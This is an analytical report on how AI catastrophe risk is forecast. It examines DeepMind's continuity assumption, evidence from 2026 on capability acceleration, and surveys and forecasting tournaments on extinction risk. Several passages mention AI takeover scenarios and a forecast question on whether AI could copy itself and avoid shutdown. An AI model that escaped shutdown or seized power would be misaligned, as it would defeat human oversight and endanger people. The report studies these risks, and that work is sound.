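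| AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people | Uses AI to help people oversee AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Favors safeguards it can put in place quickly |
| AI may speed up its own development | Expects to give AI more of the safety work |
| Capability will not make large jumps relative to the resources that go into it | Tests its approach step by step and corrects it |

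The assumptions about human limits, dates and acceleration add scenarios to the plan. If AI stalls at the human level or arrives in 2060, DeepMind will have wasted some effort, but nobody will be in more danger. The assumptions about today's methods and about jumps remove scenarios, so they are the ones that could make the plan look safer than it is.

The paper considers two ways today's methods might not last. If they stop producing progress, the plan matters less because the danger is smaller, and a forecast that ignored this possibility would overstate the risk. If a new method replaces them, DeepMind would need to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Outside its main list, the paper also mentions a sixth assumption, that dangerous abilities will first appear in leading models built by centralized developers. If people could get the same abilities by combining several easily copied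 systems, safeguards on any one of them would achieve little.

### Continuity in resources, not in time

DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. DeepMind can tolerate some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly became good at one narrow task would probably still lack other abilities needed to do serious harm.

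The assumption is that AI capability improves continuously relative to research effort, not calendar time. If research effort grows tenfold in a year, capability can rise sharply that year without violating the assumption. DeepMind thinks that AI able to do expert-level AI research could well produce what looks like a large jump in calendar time. That would still count as continuous, because research effort would have jumped too.

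The paper's growth model shows how this could happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort grows in proportion to A, and

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

The left side is the speed of improvement, and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and A becomes infinite in finite time in the model. If λ is smaller, the percentage growth rate falls over time.

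The best data on the ratio λ/β come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but not by enough to rule out runaway growth. In several other fields, including computer vision, the median estimates are above 1 but are too imprecise to show whether the true ratio is. The model overstates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by holding the stock of computers fixed. In either case A follows a smooth curve, so progress could become extremely fast without a jump in DeepMind's sense.

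DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for testing models, calls for stronger safeguards once a model can cause serious harm, and the company plans to schedule the work on them by when it expects that to happen. Suppose it expects a model to reach a dangerous threshold in 12 months, and the safeguards take six months to build. It can wait six months before starting. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model will reach the threshold on the day the work begins, six months before the safeguards are ready.

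DeepMind answers that AI should speed up safety research too. It expects AI to help with tasks that safety and capability research share, such as running experiments, so both should accelerate at roughly similar rates for now. It admits that the longer-term rates are hard to predict.

Some evidence suggests that AI doesn't help equally with every kind of safety work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were improving much faster at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. This was only one exercise, and choosing a good direction for capability research also takes judgment. But if safety work needs more judgment than capability work, it will fall behind.

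### The evidence against jumps

DeepMind's case for continuity starts with the history of technology. When thousands of people work on improving something, each usually solves a small part of the problem, so a single breakthrough rarely changes the overall result much. A broad search of past technologies found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but they were rare.

Scores on broad tests of AI have also been fairly predictable. One study extrapolated overall scores on two large benchmarks to models trained with ten times as much computing power, and was off by up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. An error of 20 points is a concern if safeguards have to be ready when a model reaches a particular score.

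Sudden gains are more common on single tasks, but the paper found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. GPT-3 did so on a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a test that researchers had chosen because language models tended to do badly on it. In both cases, training had used roughly ten or more times as much computing power as before. DeepMind argues that the most worrying risks depend on complex plans that a model must carry out reliably, so a smaller jump would leave some warning.

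The way researchers score a task can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 95 percent of the time. Researchers who counted only finished tasks would see a large jump from small gains in per-step accuracy.

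This explains some past surprises, but such surprises can still be harmful. If the task is breaking into a power company's network, the harm comes from completed attacks. DeepMind acknowledges this and adds that researchers may think of the smoother measure only after the leap has happened. It also notes that someone outside the company could discover a technique that makes a released model much more capable, giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

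DeepMind calls its evidence for continuity "relatively robust" but doesn't say how likely a large jump is. The evidence suggests a large jump is unlikely, but it comes from models much weaker than those the plan is meant to handle.

### What a large jump would do

DeepMind writes that if AI went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human work obsolete, there would very likely be "some major problem that we failed to foresee".

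Critics can fairly object that the plan is then weakest where the danger is greatest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the plan the risk of severe harm is 1 percent if progress is continuous and 50 percent if there is a large jump, and that the chance of a jump is 4 percent. The total risk is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 50, or about 3 percent. About two thirds of that comes from the jump, and a reader who saw only the 1 percent figure would miss it.

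DeepMind replies that preparing for any capability to appear at any moment would take too many resources. The less predictable AI is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at some point no company would have the resources to maintain them. DeepMind can launch emergency efforts after an occasional surprise, but not routinely. It adds that developers still have to look ahead even if progress is continuous, because the plan depends on noticing what current models can already do. Releasing models gradually helps developers notice, because millions of users may find abilities that the company missed.

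This is a good reason to spend most of the safety budget on the continuous case, but a weaker reason to have no separate plan for a jump. Such a plan could take little work if it only settled who can halt a training run, what evidence would justify halting it, and whom the company would tell. In the example above, a plan that cut the risk from 50 to 40 percent in the event of a jump would lower the total risk by 0.4 percentage points. To get the same benefit from the continuous case, the company would have to cut the risk there from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

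### OpenAI's and Anthropic's planning assumptions

OpenAI has made an assumption much like DeepMind's. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, it wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Expecting a sudden moment meant treating current systems with much more caution than they seemed to need, which is how OpenAI explained its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, as OpenAI now expects, a company can release each system and use what it learns to make the next one safe.

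Gradual release is probably the better policy if progress is continuous, since laboratory tests miss a good deal. If progress isn't continuous, lessons from one model may be of little use for the next, and the company will have given up some caution to learn them.

In 2023, Anthropic described three kinds of future. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of research could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe. Anthropic said its job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world, so that institutions could try to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

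Anthropic gave no probabilities for these three futures, but it did say what it would do in the worst one. It is easier to hold the company to that than to a promise to reconsider. But the futures differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, not in how smoothly AI improves. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could happen in any of them and leave too little time to find out which one was real.

### A faster trend or a jump in 2026

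In late 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss, giving outsiders a chance to test the continuity assumption. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes.

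METR analyzed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, five months brought as much improvement as three years had before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the data put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate.

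That looks like a break in the trend, but measures of what finished models can do show no break at the same time. Techkoll describes a research note in which METR checked two of these measures, its own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long answers. A model that reasons better at length can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss hardly changes.

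The years before 2026 fit this explanation. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on capability and the earlier GPT-4o only 127, although the two models had about the same loss. Reinforcement learning explains much of that difference. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI used little test data.

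AI capabilities have accelerated without obvious jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models. From August 2025 to March 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 to about 158.6 in five steps. The largest step was 2.8 points, not much more than the uncertainty in a single score. The kind of jump DeepMind fears should stand out on such a broad index.

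A faster trend and a one-time jump in capability are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose capability has been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps 5 points and then returns to the old trend, it rises 10 points in four months, the same as if the trend had doubled. After a year, it has risen 20 points with the jump and 30 with the faster trend. Safety planners would want to know which has happened much sooner than that, because a jump calls for closer study of one surprising model, while a faster trend also shortens every later deadline.

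Forecasters disagreed about how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had roughly doubled in speed, and the AI Futures Project based its 2027 forecast mainly on that estimate. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

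A jump caused by a larger model may still be consistent with DeepMind's assumption, because larger models usually take more computing power to train. The steeper trend after the jump matters more for planning, and both readings include it.

The speed-up may also have been a single event that reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a collection of posts updated since then, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. If both were adopting the same training technique, Anthropic's faster progress is weaker evidence that AI is improving itself, and gives less reason to expect another doubling soon.

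### Why outsiders can't settle the question

These graphs don't directly test DeepMind's assumption, because they plot progress against dates rather than resources. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly because the company suddenly put far more work into pretraining, progress would still be continuous in DeepMind's sense. If the same fall came from one idea that took little work, it would be closer to a real jump.

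gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests something like the first explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The sharp fall would then be a backlog clearing. gw calls this the explanation to beat, not an established fact. Even if it is right, the public saw two years of progress arrive in a few months, which is what a jump looks like to anyone who isn't inside the company.

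机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. Better methods and data must account for much of Anthropic's progress. Whether that progress counts as continuous depends on how much research effort went into those methods, and nobody has a good unit for research effort. DeepMind's assumption of continuous progress is reasonable, but it is almost impossible for outsiders to disprove, because DeepMind can nearly always explain a surprising gain by saying that the research behind it was more intensive or more productive than outsiders knew.

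Better access for outsiders would help somewhat. METR saw confidential data at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves. METR also says that much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations.

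### Replacing an assumption with a limit

A developer could rely less on continuity by agreeing in advance to stop at certain points. Pachocki argues that companies should use pretraining loss as a shared safety measure. Under his proposal, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A sudden improvement would then trigger a pause even if no one had predicted it.

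Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea and published his own company's loss curve in reply. But since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, a limit on loss alone would have allowed both or neither, despite the 22-point difference in capability. Anthropic also warns that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the pause finding better ways to train, as Lorica reports. Adding limits on capability scores would catch some of the gains that a loss limit misses, but companies would still need to decide what happens if a model passes two limits in one step, which DeepMind's plan doesn't address.

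### Catastrophe in disclosures to investors

AI companies that sell shares to the public also have to describe their risks to investors. Anthropic recently did so for its stock market debut, according to a brief mention in Newsroom America. American rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, but not to give a probability for any of them. A company can therefore name a catastrophe in its list of risks and leave it out of its growth plans without breaking these rules.

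Investors have little financial reason to ask for more. Suppose a share costs $100, and there is a 5 percent chance that the company's technology causes human extinction. Otherwise the share will be worth $120. The average outcome is $114, so the share looks like a good buy. The extinction risk also hardly affects how the share compares with other investments, because extinction would make those worthless too. Shareholders can lose only the money they paid, and most of the people who would die own no shares. A filing could therefore describe every material risk to investors accurately and still be a poor guide to the danger for everyone else.

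## Surveys and tournaments that ask about catastrophe directly

Economic projections and safety plans rarely give a probability for an AI catastrophe, so several research groups have asked people for one. The median answers range from 0.12 percent to 25 percent. Much of that spread comes from whom the researchers asked and which outcomes they counted.

| Study | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
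|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2,704 authors of AI papers | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming HLMI exists | None | 5% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Same tournament | 29 AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 skeptics | AI causes extinction or a near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
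| Same collaboration | 11 concerned experts | Same | 2100 | 20% |
| Survey of AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people at a summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues ran the survey of AI researchers in October 2023, and it also produced the HLMI dates discussed earlier. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15 percent replied. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

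Most respondents also got one of three more direct questions. Of those asked for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47 percent answered at least 10 percent. The share was 41 percent among those asked about the next 100 years, and 51 percent among those asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The claim that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction comes from these results.

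Because so many people did not reply, those worried about AI could be overrepresented. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague about the subject. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This low share is some reassurance about bias, but it also means most respondents were giving a quick opinion on something they had not studied. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, although Grace and colleagues found seniority made little difference to the estimates.

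The survey of AI safety leaders had a much narrower group of respondents. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on such risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean answer was 34 percent and the median was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The organizers warned of selection bias, since someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 would seldom make a career of reducing it. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and had then given them memos promoting those ideas. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, the median is good evidence only of what people in this circle believe.

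For the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute chose people because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The gap between the groups' final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent, therefore doesn't measure how common either view is, but it does show that the disagreement can persist through long discussion. Over eight weeks of reading and debate, the skeptics' median moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent, and many participants said something other than the debate had changed their minds.

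### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
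|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fall in population to below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts disagreed with each other more than they did with the superforecasters. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

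By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6 percent.

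If the four AI questions had been independent, the results would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models probably explain all four results. If those results count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. For example, they expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

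The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the forecasters with the best short-run records were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. If most short-range questions end with the world much as it was, people who expect continuity may be more likely to become superforecasters. That expectation helps them on ordinary questions but may be a weakness when they forecast whether AI will break with the past.

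### The conditions inside a risk estimate

People may give a low estimate of AI risk because they think AI is safe or because they think it will arrive late. After the tournament, the institute tried to separate these reasons by asking participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. The median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among about 20 experts.

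If one person held both of the superforecasters' median estimates, that person would have to give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5 percent. Someone who accepted the 1 percent conditional risk but was nearly certain of AGI by 2070 should report a total risk of about 1 percent, more than four times the unconditional figure. A risk estimate can therefore go out of date because AI arrives sooner than expected, even if nobody's opinion of its dangers has changed.

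This comparison has a problem, though, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, covered human extinction from any cause. Superforecasters had already put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 percent. Some may have repeated that figure, which would mean that the assumption about AGI did not change their estimate.

The survey of AI researchers is also conditional, since its question about long-run effects assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that not every researcher takes HLMI for granted, and that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) supports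 his first point, reporting that 51 percent of AI researchers thought AGI was inevitable and 24 percent did not.

But removing the condition would probably change the result little. The curve fitted earlier to the survey's HLMI dates gives about a 93 percent chance of HLMI by 2116. If AI could do no comparable harm without HLMI, the mean risk would fall from 9 percent to about 8.4 percent. That figure is still conditional, because the survey's HLMI dates are based on the assumption of no major disruption to science.

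The deadline in the question matters much more. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. They disagreed about how soon trouble would follow. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40. The gap between the groups, previously a factor of about 170, had shrunk to about 1.3. Because the institute extended the deadline and broadened the outcome at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. The skeptics did expect slower change, with a median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

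The definition of catastrophe can also leave out most of what a respondent fears. For its main estimate, the collaboration counted extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He argued that AI systems that seized power would probably make the economy grow and might well keep some people alive. A takeover could kill billions and still not meet the definition, so long as output stayed high and more than a million people survived. Someone who shared his view and answered 5 percent to the institute's question would put the total risk at about 20 percent.

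The institute's staff replied that they had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to write one that could settle a forecast. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough. The staff had also asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32 percent, compared with 20 percent for the main question, and the skeptics' median was 1 percent. So a narrow definition lowers the figures, but the two groups still disagree widely under the broader one.

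Respondents to the 2026 survey could interpret "permanent human disempowerment" in many ways. One wrote that extinction was less than 10 percent likely but that disempowerment was a significant possibility and might not be bad. Others did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands control to successors who share its values as disempowerment. The question also did not specify a cause, so the 25 percent figure includes disempowerment caused by engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers could easily report it as the chance that AI will kill everyone, though few of the 59 respondents may have meant that.

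People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe rarely say how much prevention effort they assume. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we would certainly deflect it, the risk is close to zero, but that doesn't mean we can cancel the deflection program. For asteroids and climate change, analysts can at least describe what would happen if nobody acted. It is hard to say what "no prevention" would mean for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable partly to satisfy customers.

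### How the wording moves the number

Even two questions about exactly the same event can get different answers. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. In their notation, the judged probability that A is true and not its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

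where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Breaking A into named parts usually increases its support, because each name reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

In one experiment, students estimated on average that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a 58 percent chance of being from natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32 to 53 percent. The true shares were about 92 and 8 percent, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

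Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent might, if asked about each cause separately, give 2 percent each to engineered viruses, cyberattacks, accidental war, loss of control and everything else, totaling 10 percent if the causes don't overlap. Support theory predicts this increase but doesn't show which figure is better. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained to Scientific American that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Naming the mechanisms would make the question clearer but would probably also raise the estimates.

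The theory may explain an oddity in the results of Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave lower estimates on the question that produced the 38 percent share than on the others, although it assumed HLMI and its worst category could include disasters short of extinction, both of which should have raised the estimates. Unlike the questions about extinction, it also named four other outcomes, and naming alternatives leads people to assign them more probability and the worst outcome less.

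The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction through loss of control of AI at 10 percent or more was four points higher than the share who did so for extinction from AI in general. This is odd, because the general category includes the narrower one. But different people answered the two questions, and a gap of that size between groups of 661 and 1,321 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

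The answer format can have the largest effect on estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a finding from the 2022 tournament's researchers that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when shown examples of very unlikely events. Experts who are used to small probabilities may be less suggestible, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.3 percent is still not very meaningful.

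### Why ordinary scoring fails

Forecasting contests normally reduce such problems by rewarding accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, (r − o)², where r is the probability that a forecaster reports and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who really believes the probability is p expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is lowest when r = p, so honesty pays. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be around to receive the score in the first term. Only (1 − p)r² remains, and it is lowest at r = 0. A forecaster who was 90 percent sure of doom would do best by reporting no risk at all.

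Asking about a catastrophe with survivors avoids this problem, but forecasters must still wait a long time for the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), say that short-term events that could stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks looking for such events. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

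Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate small risks accurately, because exaggerating such risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell from their Brier scores which forecaster is better.

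That number is so large because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. A contest made up of rare events would expose the exaggerator much sooner. If someone gave 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and those estimates were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none of the events happened. This makes exaggeration easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it doesn't answer their main objection, which is that skill at judging the risk of dam failures or coups may not carry over to AI.

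### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so that they can be scored without waiting to see whether the event happens. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

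It isn't obvious why rewarding people for agreeing with each other should produce the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they expect to agree on one of these, nobody gains by giving a different number. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and believes that hard work leads to the same answer, the other two can win only by modeling carefully too.

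The paper also gives a more general model, in which a forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ the truth, f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) the cost of effort. α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the reward for agreement. Her best forecast is an average of what she believes and what she expects others to say, weighted by α and π. If she thinks the others are unbiased, she expects them to say what she believes, so she reports her own belief.

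Forecasters of AI risk have good reason to expect others to disagree with them. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 20 percent but expects the average forecast to be 0.4 percent, and a prize rewards matching that average. If she cares equally about reporting her own belief and winning the prize, her best forecast is 10.2 percent. If she cares only about the prize, it is 0.4 percent. Karger and colleagues answer that nobody would expect bias from people with well-known records of accuracy. That is plausible for elections but much less so for human extinction, where nobody has a record. They respond more convincingly to the worry that forecasters will ignore evidence the other group hasn't seen. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent.

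They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast things like oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some only by lottery. People trying to match the panel predicted outcomes about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, matching the panel worked slightly less well.

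This is evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize on questions that would be settled within the month, so people trying to match them had good reason to aim at the truth. In a contest about extinction, neither the panel nor the people trying to match it will ever learn the answer, so a prize for accuracy can't give them the same incentive.

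The paper's other study asked questions closer to the kind that cannot be settled. Two teams of 12 accomplished forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 with and without various government policies, and largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives. The organizers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, since governments are most likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. Estimates of AI risk need the same care, because if governments would pause AI only after a terrifying incident, the risk given a pause could be higher than the risk without one, even if pausing makes everyone safer.

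The 2022 tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for its questions about 2050 and 2100. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and only the predictions about others determined the score. Participants therefore had no incentive to move their own forecasts toward the crowd's, but nothing directly rewarded them for making those forecasts carefully.

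The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI. Among the five experts with reciprocal scores in the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the experts. If this skill reflects general good judgment, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who have it are also more accurate on short-range questions. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They may have already known one another's opinions. Five experts are also too few to conclude much from.

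Narayanan and Kapoor see another problem for future tournaments. The tournament's medians are now public, so the easiest way to predict other forecasters' answers is to start from those numbers. Later estimates could then agree more closely without anyone having learned anything about AI.

### The case against publishing the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the failure of scoring removes the last reason to trust these estimates. Forecasters have no past events comparable to extinction caused by AI, and nothing like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from records of small ones. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear. Forecasters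 are left with personal judgment, and stating a guess to a decimal place can make it look like a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with government. They argue that officials who restrict what people may do, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owe the public a justification that reasonable people could accept. An expert estimate of 5 percent doesn't meet that standard if the experts can't explain how they reached it. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but they want governments to ignore surveys that report average probabilities without reasons, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

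O'Donovan and colleagues object to the 2023 survey on different grounds, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024 they asked 4,260 researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

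This is useful evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers worry about from day to day. It doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The result also depends on the answer categories, which separate alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment from existential risk. Together these four make up about 10 percent of answers, roughly as much as malicious use. Grouping the various kinds of misuse in the same way gives nearly 25 percent, so misuse would still be the much more common concern.

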